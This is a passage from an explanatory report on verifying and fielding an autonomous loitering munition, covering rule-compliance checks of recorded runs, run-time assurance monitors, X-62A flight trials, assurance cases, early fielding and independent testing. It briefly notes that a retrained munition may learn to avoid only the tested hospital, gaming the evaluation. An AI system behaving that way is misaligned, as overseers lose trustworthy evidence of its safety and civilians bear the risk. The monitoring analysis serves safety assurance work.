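Legal rules are hard to define mathematically too. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) concluded that engineers could not yet turn written standards into specifications a checking tool could use. Researchers have since tried using large language models to translate plain-language rules into temporal logic, but someone would still have to check that the translation keeps the rule's intended meaning.

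### Checking recorded behaviour against formal rules

Temporal logic, the formal language for rules about behaviour over time, is also useful when regulators cannot examine a robot's software and can only watch what it does. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation. A regulator writes safety rules in temporal logic, records many runs and calculates the margin by which each run obeys or breaks each rule. The method then produces three figures for each rule: the sum of all the margins, the worst margin, and the average margin among the runs that broke the rule.

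The researchers tested the method on a program that played the racing game Mario Kart and on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The rules for the game included a speed limit. The program drove the same track 100 times in the same conditions, and the runs differed because it chose its actions partly at random. The researchers then adjusted the rewards used in training, retrained the software and checked it again. Across six rules in the two settings, the rate at which runs obeyed the rules rose by an average of 43.8%. On the physical robot, compliance with a rule about smooth movement improved by 27%.

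The sum of the margins improved for all six rules, but the worst margin improved for only three. This can easily happen. Suppose the example munition has to stay at least 50 metres from a hospital, and testers record these margins in metres over four flights:

| | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 | Flight 4 | Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40 | 30 | 20 | −15 | 75 | −15 |
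| After retraining | 60 | 50 | 45 | −30 | 125 | −30 |

The sum has risen by two-thirds, yet the munition now comes within 20 metres of the hospital, where before it came within 35.

Sakano and colleagues suggest examining rare, severe failures when the worst margin is far below the average among the violations. Here there is only one violation, so the worst margin and the average are equal, and the rule would not prompt an examination. A regulator should also examine each violation individually when there are few of them.

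If the example munition obeyed the hospital rule on all 100 test flights, testers could rule out only violation rates above about 3%, and only for conditions like those they flew. Sakano and colleagues do not address which situations a regulator should test or how to find rare events. Their method suits the munition's rules about position, speed and time, because the flight recorder has the necessary data. To check a rule against attacking tractors, someone would also have to identify what was on the ground. If the developer retrains the munition against the same rules, the army should hold back some locations for the final check, or the munition may learn to avoid only the hospital in the trials.

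### Run-time assurance

Testing can show that autonomous software sometimes misbehaves without showing how to stop the misbehavior. Run-time assurance adds a simple monitor that can override the software. The Department of Defense describes this as a predictable "wrapper" around the software. The monitor does not depend on how the software works, so programmers can replace the software and keep the monitor.

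To keep the example munition inside its search area, the monitor has to intervene before the munition reaches the edge. Suppose the munition flies at 60 metres a second and turns with its wings banked at 45 degrees. Its turning radius is:

radius = speed² / (gravity × tan 45°) = 60² / 9.81 ≈ 367 metres

An aircraft flying straight at the edge moves 367 metres forward while turning to run alongside it. A half-second delay before the turn adds 30 metres, and a tailwind of 12 metres a second adds about 120 more. The monitor therefore has to act roughly 520 metres from the edge.

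A monitor that used distance alone would keep the munition out of a wide strip along the whole edge of the search area. In a square area with 2-kilometre sides, only 23% would be left free. A monitor that took account of the munition's direction could allow it much closer to the edge when it was flying parallel to it, but would be more complicated and so harder to verify. The guidebook likewise lists defining the safety boundary, and checking it in real time, among the method's significant challenges.

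Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), divide a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. For the munition, these guards might check that the sun is high enough, that the camera has not frozen, and that the munition is inside its area. All three are fairly easy to measure.

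A monitor that detects the classifier's mistakes is much harder to build. Suppose the classifier would cause mistaken attacks in 3 of every 1,000 activations, and a monitor stops 80% of these by recognising unfamiliar pictures. The rate falls to 6 in 10,000, exactly the limit that the army set for the classifier. To show at 95% confidence that the monitor stops at least 80% of mistakes, testers would need it to stop 14 out of 14. At the classifier's error rate, collecting that many mistakes would take about 4,700 flights. Testers could create mistakes deliberately with the patterns from adversarial testing, but the monitor may be better at recognising those than mistakes that occur naturally. If it learned from the same photographs as the classifier, it may also miss the same things.

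The system also needs a safe action to take when the monitor detects a problem. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect this, but detection alone doesn't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop or keep to less hazardous conditions. A munition that is searching can fly to its safe point, but in the last second of a dive it may be too low to pull up, and turning away from a bus could send it into a house.

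### The X-62A trials

The US Air Force has used such a monitor to test AI that changes between flights. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that different software can control it. In early December 2022, developers loaded their AI onto the aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California and made several flights over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Less than three years earlier, the ACE programme's algorithms had controlled only simulated aircraft.

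The project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, DefenseScoop reported. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. The last part of the campaign included the first in-air dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and one flown by a human. DARPA says such demonstrations continued in 2024.

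An official on the project told AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, that the aircraft's "safety trip" system let the team fly the AI, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. The official also called live flights critical for checking how the AI's behaviour differed from that in the simulator.

The trials are good evidence that a monitor can make frequent software changes practical during testing, but weak evidence about the safety of any one version of the AI. Even 21 flights of unchanged software without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 13%, and this software kept changing. Evidence about the safety trip system is more likely to accumulate across flights, provided that it stayed the same. To judge the system, an assessor would want to know how often it intervened, how often it should have, and how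 close the aircraft came to its limits.

Results from a test aircraft may not apply to an uncrewed weapon. The X-62A test aircraft carries a crew, who can notice trouble that no sensor was designed to measure. It also lands after each flight, so engineers recover all the data. The Department of Defense suggests testing combat software on progressively more demanding substitutes, from simulations to small drones to aircraft such as the X-62A, before using the final aircraft. At each step, engineers must recheck whether the software's assumptions about speed, sensors and handling still hold.

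The X-62A has since flown missile-evasion tests with AI from Lockheed Martin, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests Aboard U.S. Air Force*. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School helped define the threats and evaluate the software's decisions. BoltFlight calls the result "validated" autonomy, which is a strong claim for a few flights of a test aircraft. To support it, testers would need to show how many attacks the AI faced, how many it escaped, and how closely the attacks resembled a real enemy's.

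For the example munition, a monitor like the X-62A's would let developers try a new autopilot sooner and with less risk of losing the aircraft. It would do little for a new classifier, because it can detect a dangerous manoeuvre from the aircraft's altitude and speed but can't use those measurements to distinguish a well-flown dive at a tractor from one at a tank.

### How an assurance case joins the evidence

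By this point the munition's programme might have a proof about its autopilot, a simulator report, a list of disguises and several hundred flights. An assurance case connects them in a written argument. It starts with a broad claim about the system and keeps dividing it into narrower claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for "side claims" that justify each step, for example by explaining why the narrower claims are enough to support the broader one.

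The munition's main claim is that it strikes a non-target in no more than 1 in 1,000 activations. The army has already divided that limit among four causes, which gives the case its structure:

| Narrower claim | Main evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The munition almost never leaves its search area | Proof about the autopilot; navigation trials | Jamming may cause larger errors than the proof assumes |
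| The classifier seldom mistakes a non-target for a tank | Flights; simulations checked against flights | Farms in the war zone may look different from the test farms |
| A munition that dives on a tank seldom hits something else | Flights with inert warheads | Engineers later replaced the processor |
| Other causes add very little | Hazard analysis; trials with operators | The list of causes may be incomplete |

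Dividing the claim need not reduce statistical confidence. If the overall rate is too high, at least one of the four rates must exceed its own limit. If each rate has a separate test at 95% confidence, the munition has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that rate. Since it must pass all four tests, the chance of wrongly accepting it is also at most 5%.

The last row is the weak point. Testers can measure how often operators draw the search area in the wrong place, but they cannot design a separate test for a cause that nobody has thought of. Only flights of the complete system could reveal such a cause, and demonstrating that the system meets this row's limit of 1 in 10,000 would take almost 30,000 flights. In practice a programme would rely on expert judgment here, and it should state this in its assurance case.

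Bloomfield and colleagues call reasons to doubt a claim "defeaters". Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false, as when a munition leaves its area during a trial. Others only weaken the evidence for it, as when testers learn that the navigation recorder was faulty. The team behind the case has to answer each defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt. If nobody can answer the doubt about foreign farms, for example, the army could limit the claim to regions with farms like those in the tests.

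Looking for defeaters helps protect against an assurance case that includes only favorable evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-case to try to refute the claim. They also held two workshops at which British officials and specialists from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in the templates. The workshops showed that experts could find and discuss weaknesses, but not that weapons with assurance cases have fewer accidents.

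Assessors cannot yet calculate a reliable figure for overall confidence in an assurance case. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the calculation as "very much a research topic" and expect that assessors will often have to express their confidence in words. The Department of Defense also warns that uncertainties are difficult to combine with subjective judgments, and that assurance cases take a lot of time to write and maintain. For a munition with monthly updates, an out-of-date case could be worse than a short one, because officials may trust an argument based on evidence from an earlier classifier.

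### Matching methods to claims

The table applies each method to four claims that the army might want to make about the example munition.

| Method | It stays inside the search area | It seldom strikes a non-target | It resists disguises | It obeys an order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and mixed trials | Good evidence if the flight model matches real flights | Depends on how realistic the pictures are | Covers only disguises that engineers have modelled | Good evidence if the delays are realistic |
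| Automated search | Finds winds and headings that cause trouble | Finds dangerous conditions but gives no rate | Finds weaknesses among modelled disguises | Finds badly timed orders |
| Adversarial testing | Finds jamming that misleads it | Finds objects that attract a dive | Shows which of the disguises tried will work | Finds ways to block or fake an order |
| Formal proof | Can prove it, within limits on wind and navigation error | Cannot prove it without a definition of a non-target | Can prove it only for small changes to particular pictures | Can prove that the software acts on an order it receives |
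| Checks of recorded flights | Measure the margin on those flights | Need someone to identify the objects | Show results only for disguises flown | Measure the response on those flights |
| Run-time assurance | Can enforce it if navigation works | Needs a separate way to recognise mistakes | Adds little unless it uses a different sensor | Can enforce it if the order arrives and there is time |

The evidence is strongest for the claims about the search area and the order to stop, because engineers can define both exactly and measure them in flight. It is weakest for the claims about non-targets and disguises, which depend heavily on the classifier's inputs. A programme could therefore pass many tests and still lack good evidence for the two claims that matter most to people on the ground.

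### Gaps in the methods

The IEEE working group, with members from industry, universities and government, identified gaps that affect autonomous systems in general. Leahy and colleagues cover only verification and mostly leave the separate problem of verifying AI to others, so their list of gaps is probably incomplete for a weapon with a trained classifier.

Leahy and colleagues describe a gap between broad goals and requirements for particular parts. Their example is a vehicle that should have fewer than one accident per million hours. Measuring that rate would mean fielding the vehicle unverified for a long time, which nobody wants to do, so engineers derive requirements for its sensors, brakes and software. The army did the same when it divided its limit among four causes. Leahy and colleagues call for research on how to check that such requirements are correct and complete, and for standard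 ways to specify ethical, legal and social expectations.

A related difficulty is that engineers describe each part of a system in different terms. A rule such as stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian involves camera signals, a decision that the object is a person, and the force on the brakes. Engineers may be able to verify each separately, but Leahy and colleagues consider it far from simple to combine the results into a claim about the whole vehicle. In the munition, a proof about the autopilot concerns coordinates and the classifier's test results concern pictures, so someone has to show that a mark on the picture leads to the right coordinates on the ground.

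They also want each system to detect when its model of its surroundings has become inaccurate, and engineers to work out what a system should do when it can no longer behave as its designers intended. The munition, for example, can fly to a safe point only while it has enough fuel and can determine its position. More ambitiously, a system might rerun its own tests after its surroundings changed, although engineers would then have to verify the testing software.

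Engineers also lack good ways to verify the software that plans actions or diagnoses faults. With ordinary programs, they can measure how much of the code their tests have run. Leahy and colleagues want a similar measure for the models that autonomous systems use to represent themselves and their surroundings. Tests of the munition might run every line of its route-planning code but use only maps without power lines.

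Finally, the group wants engineers to present verification results differently to different people. A developer needs the pictures that the classifier got wrong, while a commander needs to know when not to launch. Leahy and colleagues also count bystanders among the people with an interest in the results. For weapons this creates a conflict, because if an army told farmers which of their machines its classifier mistakes for tanks, the enemy would find out too.

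## What happens when systems are fielded at lower readiness?

Armies often want a weapon before the evidence that it works is complete. If enemy tanks are breaking through, a munition that works fairly well this summer may be more useful than a proven one in two years. An army that fields a weapon early knows less about how often it fails. How much that matters depends on how many munitions it issues, where soldiers use them, and how soon anyone notices a fault.

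### Faster routes into service

The US military has several routes that are quicker than a major programme. Officials can sometimes skip the readiness assessment when a need is urgent. The middle tier of acquisition is for programmes that should finish within five years. Its rapid prototyping branch builds working models and may leave them with troops afterwards, while its rapid fielding branch buys proven equipment. Units also run operational experiments, in which soldiers try new equipment and report back to the engineers.

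Programmes often enter the fast track before their technology is ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. Of eight current programmes that GAO examined for this, seven still had immature technologies. Many technologies were below level 6 and some were below level 3, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). Below level 3, developers have not yet shown by experiment that the critical functions are feasible. (The headline misreads GAO, whose 12 years is the average time major programmes take to deliver a capability, not how late they are.)

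Department of Defense policy does not clearly require fast-track programmes to start with mature technology. GAO recommended that they either start with it or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed. GAO also reported that some fast-track programmes were ending without anything troops could use. These failures waste money and time, but the same gaps in technology endanger people only when a programme delivers a weapon.

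### When does a trial become fielding?

DoDD 3000.09 requires senior approval before fielding but not before tests, exercises and experiments. Prototypes count as fielded once they are available for operational use. Suppose a brigade receives twenty of the example munitions:

| What the brigade does with them | Has the army fielded them? |
|---|---|
| Flies them with inert warheads on a range at home | No, this is a test |
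| Takes live ones to an exercise abroad and sends them back afterwards | Probably not |
| Keeps the live ones after the exercise in case the enemy attacks | Yes, because they are available for operational use |
| Fires them at enemy tanks to find out whether the army should buy more | Yes, because combat is operational use whatever the purpose |

The change from the second row to the third is easy to miss because the brigade keeps munitions it already has, so nobody has to order anything or sign for a delivery. The exercise might also be close enough to the enemy that the commander always meant to use the munitions if fighting broke out. In that case, they were arguably available for operational use from the day they arrived.

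A new US initiative makes the distinction more important. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare for the command. The project will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Its leaders, Owen West of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Navy SEAL Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

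Nothing in these accounts suggests that Agincourt is exempt from the directive. A unit that tests an autonomous weapon in combat has fielded it, so the senior officials must approve the weapon first unless an exemption or a waiver applies. But people who think of a deployment as a test may not ask for that approval.

Combining testing and deployment in one organisation could add to the confusion between trials and missions. National Law Review lists a single joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment, and a Senate proposal would create a similar command with its own operational test authority. This arrangement means faults can be fixed faster, but the same people may then be deciding whether a flight over enemy territory was a trial or a mission. The command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines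 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, West and Strasiser expect Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has.

### What immature technology does to cost and schedule

Most of the statistical evidence on low readiness concerns money and time. In 2007 GAO reported that costs had risen by 32.3% in programmes that began development with immature technologies, but only 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. A year earlier, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reported that research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9% after an immature start. Some of the difference between mature and immature starts may have other causes, since programmes that use mature technology often have easier goals.

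Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, looked at delays in 28 NASA programmes. They compared the time each programme took with its first estimate:

slippage = (actual duration − estimated duration) / estimated duration

| Readiness level at the start | Average slippage |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
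| 8 | 7% |

A programme that began at level 4 and expected to take five years would, on average, have taken almost nine. The researchers fitted a curve to these averages:

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

On this curve, each additional level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The data are less regular, with slippage falling sharply between levels 5 and 6 and hardly at all between levels 6 and 7. With only about six programmes at each level, one unusual spacecraft could have changed that pattern, so it is weak support for the Pentagon's choice of level 6 for Milestone B over GAO's preference for level 7. At every level, at least one programme finished almost on time. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011) later disputed several of the study's assertions about readiness and schedule risk.

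Averaging also hides weak components. Dubos and colleagues averaged the components' levels, weighted by each one's share of the cost, and rounded the result down. Suppose the example munition's airframe is at level 7 and accounts for half the cost, its datalink is at level 6 and accounts for a fifth, and its classifier is at level 4 and accounts for the rest. The weighted average is 5.9, so the munition counts as level 5, even though the classifier, the component most likely to make it kill the wrong person, is only at level 4.

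None of these figures measures harm. A programme that skipped half its trials and delivered a dangerous weapon on time would show no slippage. The figures also describe programmes that *started development* with immature technology, many of which had years to correct it before anyone used the product. They are good evidence that starting early often fails to save time, but they don't show what happens when soldiers receive a weapon that is still immature.

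### Replicator and the push for numbers

Replicator was an earlier attempt to field autonomous systems quickly. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, set a goal of several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years, to keep pace with China. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected Replicator to force decisions about which AI was mature and trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was reviewing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

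A second phase, Replicator 2, dealt with defence against drones and is now called Domestic Shield. JIATF-401, the task force that runs it, claimed in *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026) to have shown that "speed and accountability can coexist".

In July 2025, Hegseth set another target, to give every squad low-cost, expendable drones by the end of 2026, with priority for units in the Indo-Pacific, DefenseScoop reported. He called for "risk-taking" and told senior officers to set the tone. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), the memorandum that set the target, also promised investment in loitering munitions, the class that includes the example munition.

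Targets like these are easy to check, and they can push a slow organisation into placing orders. But a count of deliveries shows only that soldiers have the drones. An army that received 5,000 example munitions on time would meet such a target whether the classifier mistook one tractor in a million for a tank or one in a hundred. Early use may not show how reliable a weapon is either, because a failed weapon may leave little or nothing to study, as happened with the US Navy's radar-hunting missile.

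### The case for speed

Hegseth mainly argues that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he concludes from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins a war and that an army needs a system built to adapt. If the enemy changes its nets every two months, a test campaign that lasts two summers will certify the munition against nets the enemy no longer uses. Combat also shows how the real enemy will behave, which no test range can do.

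Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose the example munition's army is at war and attacks tanks 200 times a month during the five months a year when the munition could fly. It now uses artillery, and the enemy's return fire kills one gunner per 100 missions. The full trials would take two summers, during which the army would carry out 2,000 artillery missions and lose 20 gunners. The artillery hits a non-target once in 500 missions, or 4 times over the two summers. If the munition hits a non-target once in 400 missions, it would do so 5 times. In that case, waiting for proof that the munition meets its limit of 1 in 1,000 would prevent one mistaken strike, but 20 gunners would die.

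That is a strong argument, and officials who delay a weapon should have to answer it. But it assumes that the army knows the rate is 1 in 400. Suppose the munition has made only 300 flights, all without choosing a non-target. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, which would mean 20 mistaken strikes over the same 2,000 missions. If the enemy moves its tanks into farmyards, where the munition hits a non-target in 5% of flights, there would be 100. The army can't know the rate without running the trials that the argument proposes to skip. The law of war also does not let a commander simply trade the lives of farmers for those of gunners.

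Some delays produce no evidence, and shortening them sacrifices little. For example, a base waiting for permission to switch on a jammer it already owns gains no safety from the wait. DoD Inspector General (2026) sent staff to ten US military sites where drones had intruded and interviewed officials from 31 defence organisations. It concluded that "a large percentage of installations" did not have approval to use counter-drone systems, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The services had different paperwork, and officials in the same service interpreted the policies differently.

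Ukraine's experience is less certain to apply to an army at peace. A force in daily combat soon finds out whether a software change worked. Without combat results, an army can update its drones just as often but may only be replacing one untested version with another.

### Delay as an operational risk

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 set rules to speed up the fielding of counter-drone weapons. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov reported that where testing indicates "low or manageable risk", officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while they complete the longer-term documents. Officials must also use test results that another service or agency has already accepted. Services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

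Under the corrected copy of 5 November, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401. The changes Vincent describes concern which lawyers handle and coordinate the reviews, not the interim approvals.

Much of this is reasonable. Delay is a real risk, and writing it down makes officials consider it. Many counter-drone systems defend bases against machines while an operator watches, so mistakes are often less serious than a strike on a farmhouse. The memorandum does not change the rules on when commanders may use the systems, and under it a delivery counts as a success only once operators can use the system lawfully and safely.

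An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one. If there is none, officials have an incentive to approve when the evidence is evenly balanced, because approval takes less work and attracts less attention. Requiring a short signed statement of the risk in either case would correct this with little extra work.

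Shared test results also need some care. A radio that resists jamming in one service's tests will probably resist the same jamming in another's, but a classifier that another service tested in a desert may do badly at a base beside a city, where there are more birds, kites and light aircraft. The rule covers commanders who face the same threat, but an enemy drone can be much harder to recognise against a different background.

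The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems, so it would not apply to the example munition. A similar principle for attack weapons would be harder to defend, because the munition searches for targets among people uninvolved in the fighting. Agincourt's leaders say that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". They also propose to judge success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a solution that the military can supply in quantity, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Unless they also measure mistakes, a unit could do well on speed with imprecise weapons.

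### What early fielding puts at risk

The army's own soldiers are also in danger. The classifier's flights at level 6 included tractors, lorries and an ambulance, but no friendly tanks. If both sides drive similar vehicles, the classifier may not be able to tell them apart. The army would rely on drawing the search area beyond its own front line, but this protection fails if the line moves during a flight. Mature weapons carry this risk too, as the Patriot shootdowns showed, but testers have had fewer chances to find it in an immature one.

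Civilians bear more of the risk when a system is fielded both early and in large numbers. A fault that appears once in 200 flights would probably cause one or two mistaken strikes if the army launched 200 munitions and then checked the results. If the army launched 5,000 before checking, it should expect about 25 mistaken strikes.

Early fielding can also lead operators to trust a system too little or too much. If the munition hits an ambulance in its first month, crews may refuse to use it even after engineers correct the fault, and the army loses the benefit of fielding it early. A good first month can be just as misleading. A munition that hits a non-target once in 200 launches on average has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in its first 200, and its crews might then reasonably conclude that they no longer need to check the targets it chooses.

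### A narrower envelope and closer supervision

An army that fields the example munition early can reduce these risks by limiting where it flies and who chooses the target. The classifier is at level 6 only for undisguised vehicles on open farmland, so the first limit should be to fly the munition only over open farmland. With 10% of missions in farmyards, the army expected about 30 strikes on non-targets in 5,000 launches. Without those 500 missions, it would expect 4 or 5 in the remaining 4,500.

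The limit must be built into the munition as well as written in the manual. Engineers could load a map of buildings into the munition and have a separate monitor block any dive within 300 metres of one. Old maps will omit new barns, and the monitor needs accurate navigation, but this is still more dependable than relying on a tired soldier to remember a rule. However, the enemy can then shelter its tanks beside farmhouses, which also puts the people inside in danger from other weapons.

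Under closer supervision, the munition would circle, send the operator a picture and dive only after the operator approved. Suppose its classifier picks a non-target once in 100 activations, the highest rate consistent with its 300 clean flights. If operators wrongly approve one in 20 of these mistakes, the rate of mistaken attacks falls to 5 in 10,000, just inside the classifier's limit of 6. To show at 95% confidence that operators wrongly approve no more than one in 20, testers could plant 59 mistakes in realistic missions and check that operators reject them all.

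Jamming can undo this. If the enemy cuts the radio link in a fifth of flights and the munition then attacks without approval, the rate becomes:

(0.20 × 1/100) + (0.80 × 5/10,000) = 24 in 10,000

This is four times the limit. The munition should therefore fly to its safe point when it loses the link. The army would lose up to a fifth of its attacks and the enemy would have another reason to jam, but the alternative removes the safeguard when the operator cannot see what is happening.

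Testers also have to make the planted mistakes rare, because an operator who expects one wrong picture in three will look closely at every picture. After approving 99 correct dives in a row, an operator may approve the hundredth without looking. Supervision also doesn't prevent a munition that dives at the right tank from hitting the car beside it.

### Staged release

Instead of issuing the munition to the whole army at once, the programme could release it in stages and set the conditions for each stage in advance:

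| Stage | Who has it | Who chooses the target | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two companies | The operator approves each dive | Operators reject all 59 planted mistakes; no munition leaves its search area |
| 2 | One brigade | The operator approves each dive | The classifier meets its limit at 95% confidence |
| 3 | The brigade, then others | The munition, after senior approval | Continued monitoring |

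The first two stages produce evidence without giving the classifier the final decision. Each time the munition flags an object for attack, the programme records whether the object was a target. Flagging a tractor counts as a classifier error even if the operator refuses the attack and nobody is hurt. Analysts should check a sample of the pictures the operator approved, since the operator may have been wrong too.

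The directive fits this plan fairly well. If the first version cannot attack anything that an operator has not selected, it is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. Adding the autonomous mode later would require the review, which would give officials a chance to examine the evidence. It is less clear whether the review is needed if the autonomous mode is already in the software but disabled. A programme could claim that the weapon has no such mode, but one mistaken update could switch it on. It would be safer to leave that code out until the third stage.

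Demonstrating the classifier's limit takes 4,992 activations without a wrong request, so at 200 missions a month for five months a year, the second stage could take five summers. The army could shorten this by flying unarmed munitions over similar terrain, but each retraining of the classifier would make the earlier flights less useful as evidence. The army may have to keep operators in control for years, or admit that it wants to move to the third stage with weaker evidence.

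### Monitoring and withdrawal

Monitoring is useful only if the army has decided what result will make it stop. Suppose it suspends use of the munition after a second strike on a non-target within the first 500 launches:

| True rate of strikes on non-targets | Chance of suspension within 500 launches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, the army's limit | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% |
| 1 in 100, but the army learns of only half the strikes | 71% |

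The rule seldom stops an acceptable munition and usually stops a very bad one. At a rate of 1 strike in 100 launches, the second strike, which triggers the suspension, comes after about 200 launches on average. If the army learns of only half the strikes, the suspension comes after an average of about 400 launches and four strikes.

Finding out about mistakes is as important as counting them. The munition should send its last pictures and the classifier's score before impact, and a surveillance drone could photograph the site afterwards. Local people may be the only witnesses to a strike on a car, so the programme should have a way to receive their reports. The crew that launched the munition should not alone decide whether it hit the right target, because they have reasons to believe it did.

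The army must also be able to withdraw the munition. An order to stop may not reach a unit that is surrounded or out of contact, and a commander under attack may ignore it. One answer is a time limit in the software, which would switch off the munition's autonomous mode after 90 days unless the programme renewed it. Each renewal would depend on the latest results. The limit would be similar to the time-limited approvals in the counter-drone memorandum, and would prevent a temporary permission from becoming permanent because nobody reviewed it.

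With automatic expiry, a unit might lose the mode in the middle of a battle, or an enemy might learn how to trigger the lock. Commanders would probably need a way to extend use of the mode for a few days, with a record of who did so. Withdrawal is also much easier to order when the army has something else to use. If it has sold its guns to pay for munitions, officials will find it very hard to suspend the munitions after two mistakes.

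### Risks that remain for the example munition

Even with all these measures, the army would field a classifier that nobody has tested in a prototype munition under operational conditions. The first combat flights would expose it to the vibration, heat and hurried launches that a level 7 trial should have covered. Requiring an operator's approval makes a resulting mistake less likely to kill someone, but a frozen camera could still hide a child who walks up to the tank after the operator approves the dive.

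A fault shared by many munitions could cause harm before monitoring detects it. If farmers bring out an unfamiliar type of harvester on the same morning, while the brigade has forty munitions in the air, the rule about a second strike may take effect too late. The army could limit how many fly at once during the first two stages, although massed attacks may be the main reason it wanted the munitions.

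If the munition destroys thirty tanks in its first month, commanders will also ask to have the limits relaxed so they can use it in woods and villages, citing gunners who have died. The classifier is only at level 3 or 4 for woods and nets, so those successes are almost no evidence of how well it would work there. The programme should treat such a request as a new use and test the munition in separate flights against hidden tanks and decoys.

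## Who checks the evidence, and what have audits found?

Officials deciding whether the example munition may hunt in woods will rely on test results from other people, most of whom want it to succeed. The contractor earns more if the army orders more, the programme office has promised a delivery date, and the commanders asking for wider use have already watched the munition destroy tanks. The results can look too good without anyone lying, if someone picks an easy test field or decides that one bad flight did not count.

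### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

| Body | Its part in the evidence | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Runs many of the developmental tests; holds the design data and often the software | Earns money if the weapon enters production |
| Programme office | Plans and pays for tests; briefs reviewers | Answers for cost and schedule |
| Service test agency | Runs operational tests with ordinary troops | Separate from the programme, but part of the service that wants the weapon |
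| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Approves test plans and evaluates results for programmes on its oversight list | Reports to the secretary and to Congress; buys nothing |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) | Issues guidance on testing AI | Also has to speed up the adoption of AI |
| Working group under DoDD 3000.09 | Advises the officials who conduct the senior review | Depends on evidence that others produce |

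Congress created DOT&E in 1983 so that someone outside the buying organisations would judge whether weapons work. CDAO officials, by contrast, told GAO that their Responsible AI Division was meant to build trust through rigorous assessment and monitoring while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". Those aims conflict when the barrier is a test, such as a two-summer flight trial, rather than needless paperwork. The CDAO may also have a new name. An announcement carried by Soldier Systems (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, and continues existing programmes "under the new banner".

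### Why independence matters

The army's limit for any single condition, such as haze, is one strike on a non-target per 100 flights. Demonstrating this takes 299 flights without such a strike. Suppose the munition makes 300 flights in haze and hits a parked trailer on one of them. The contractor discovers that a faulty transmitter on the test range had disturbed the munition's navigation, and asks the testers to void that flight. The munition passes only if they agree, because that leaves 299 clean flights.

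The contractor may be right, since it would be unfair to blame the munition for the range's equipment. But the enemy will also disturb the munition's navigation. And if the transmitter was faulty during 20 flights, voiding only the one that went badly makes the munition look better than it is. The decision should be made by someone with no stake in it, like the board that scored the JASSM missile's test shots, under rules the army wrote before the trial.

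Independent testers know the system less well than its engineers and may miss a weakness that an engineer could have pointed out. Their findings also do not guarantee a repair, as Patriot's known software faults showed.

### The 2025 cut to the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the rapid deployment of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible, because the services have their own test agencies. But whether DOT&E's checks are redundant depends on how often they catch faults that the services missed, which the savings estimate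 doesn't measure.

The cut removed about half of the staff then in post. GAO used the 126 civilian positions the office was authorised to fill as its baseline, so the reduction to 30 was about three-quarters by that measure, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By September 2025 the office had recovered to 45 positions.

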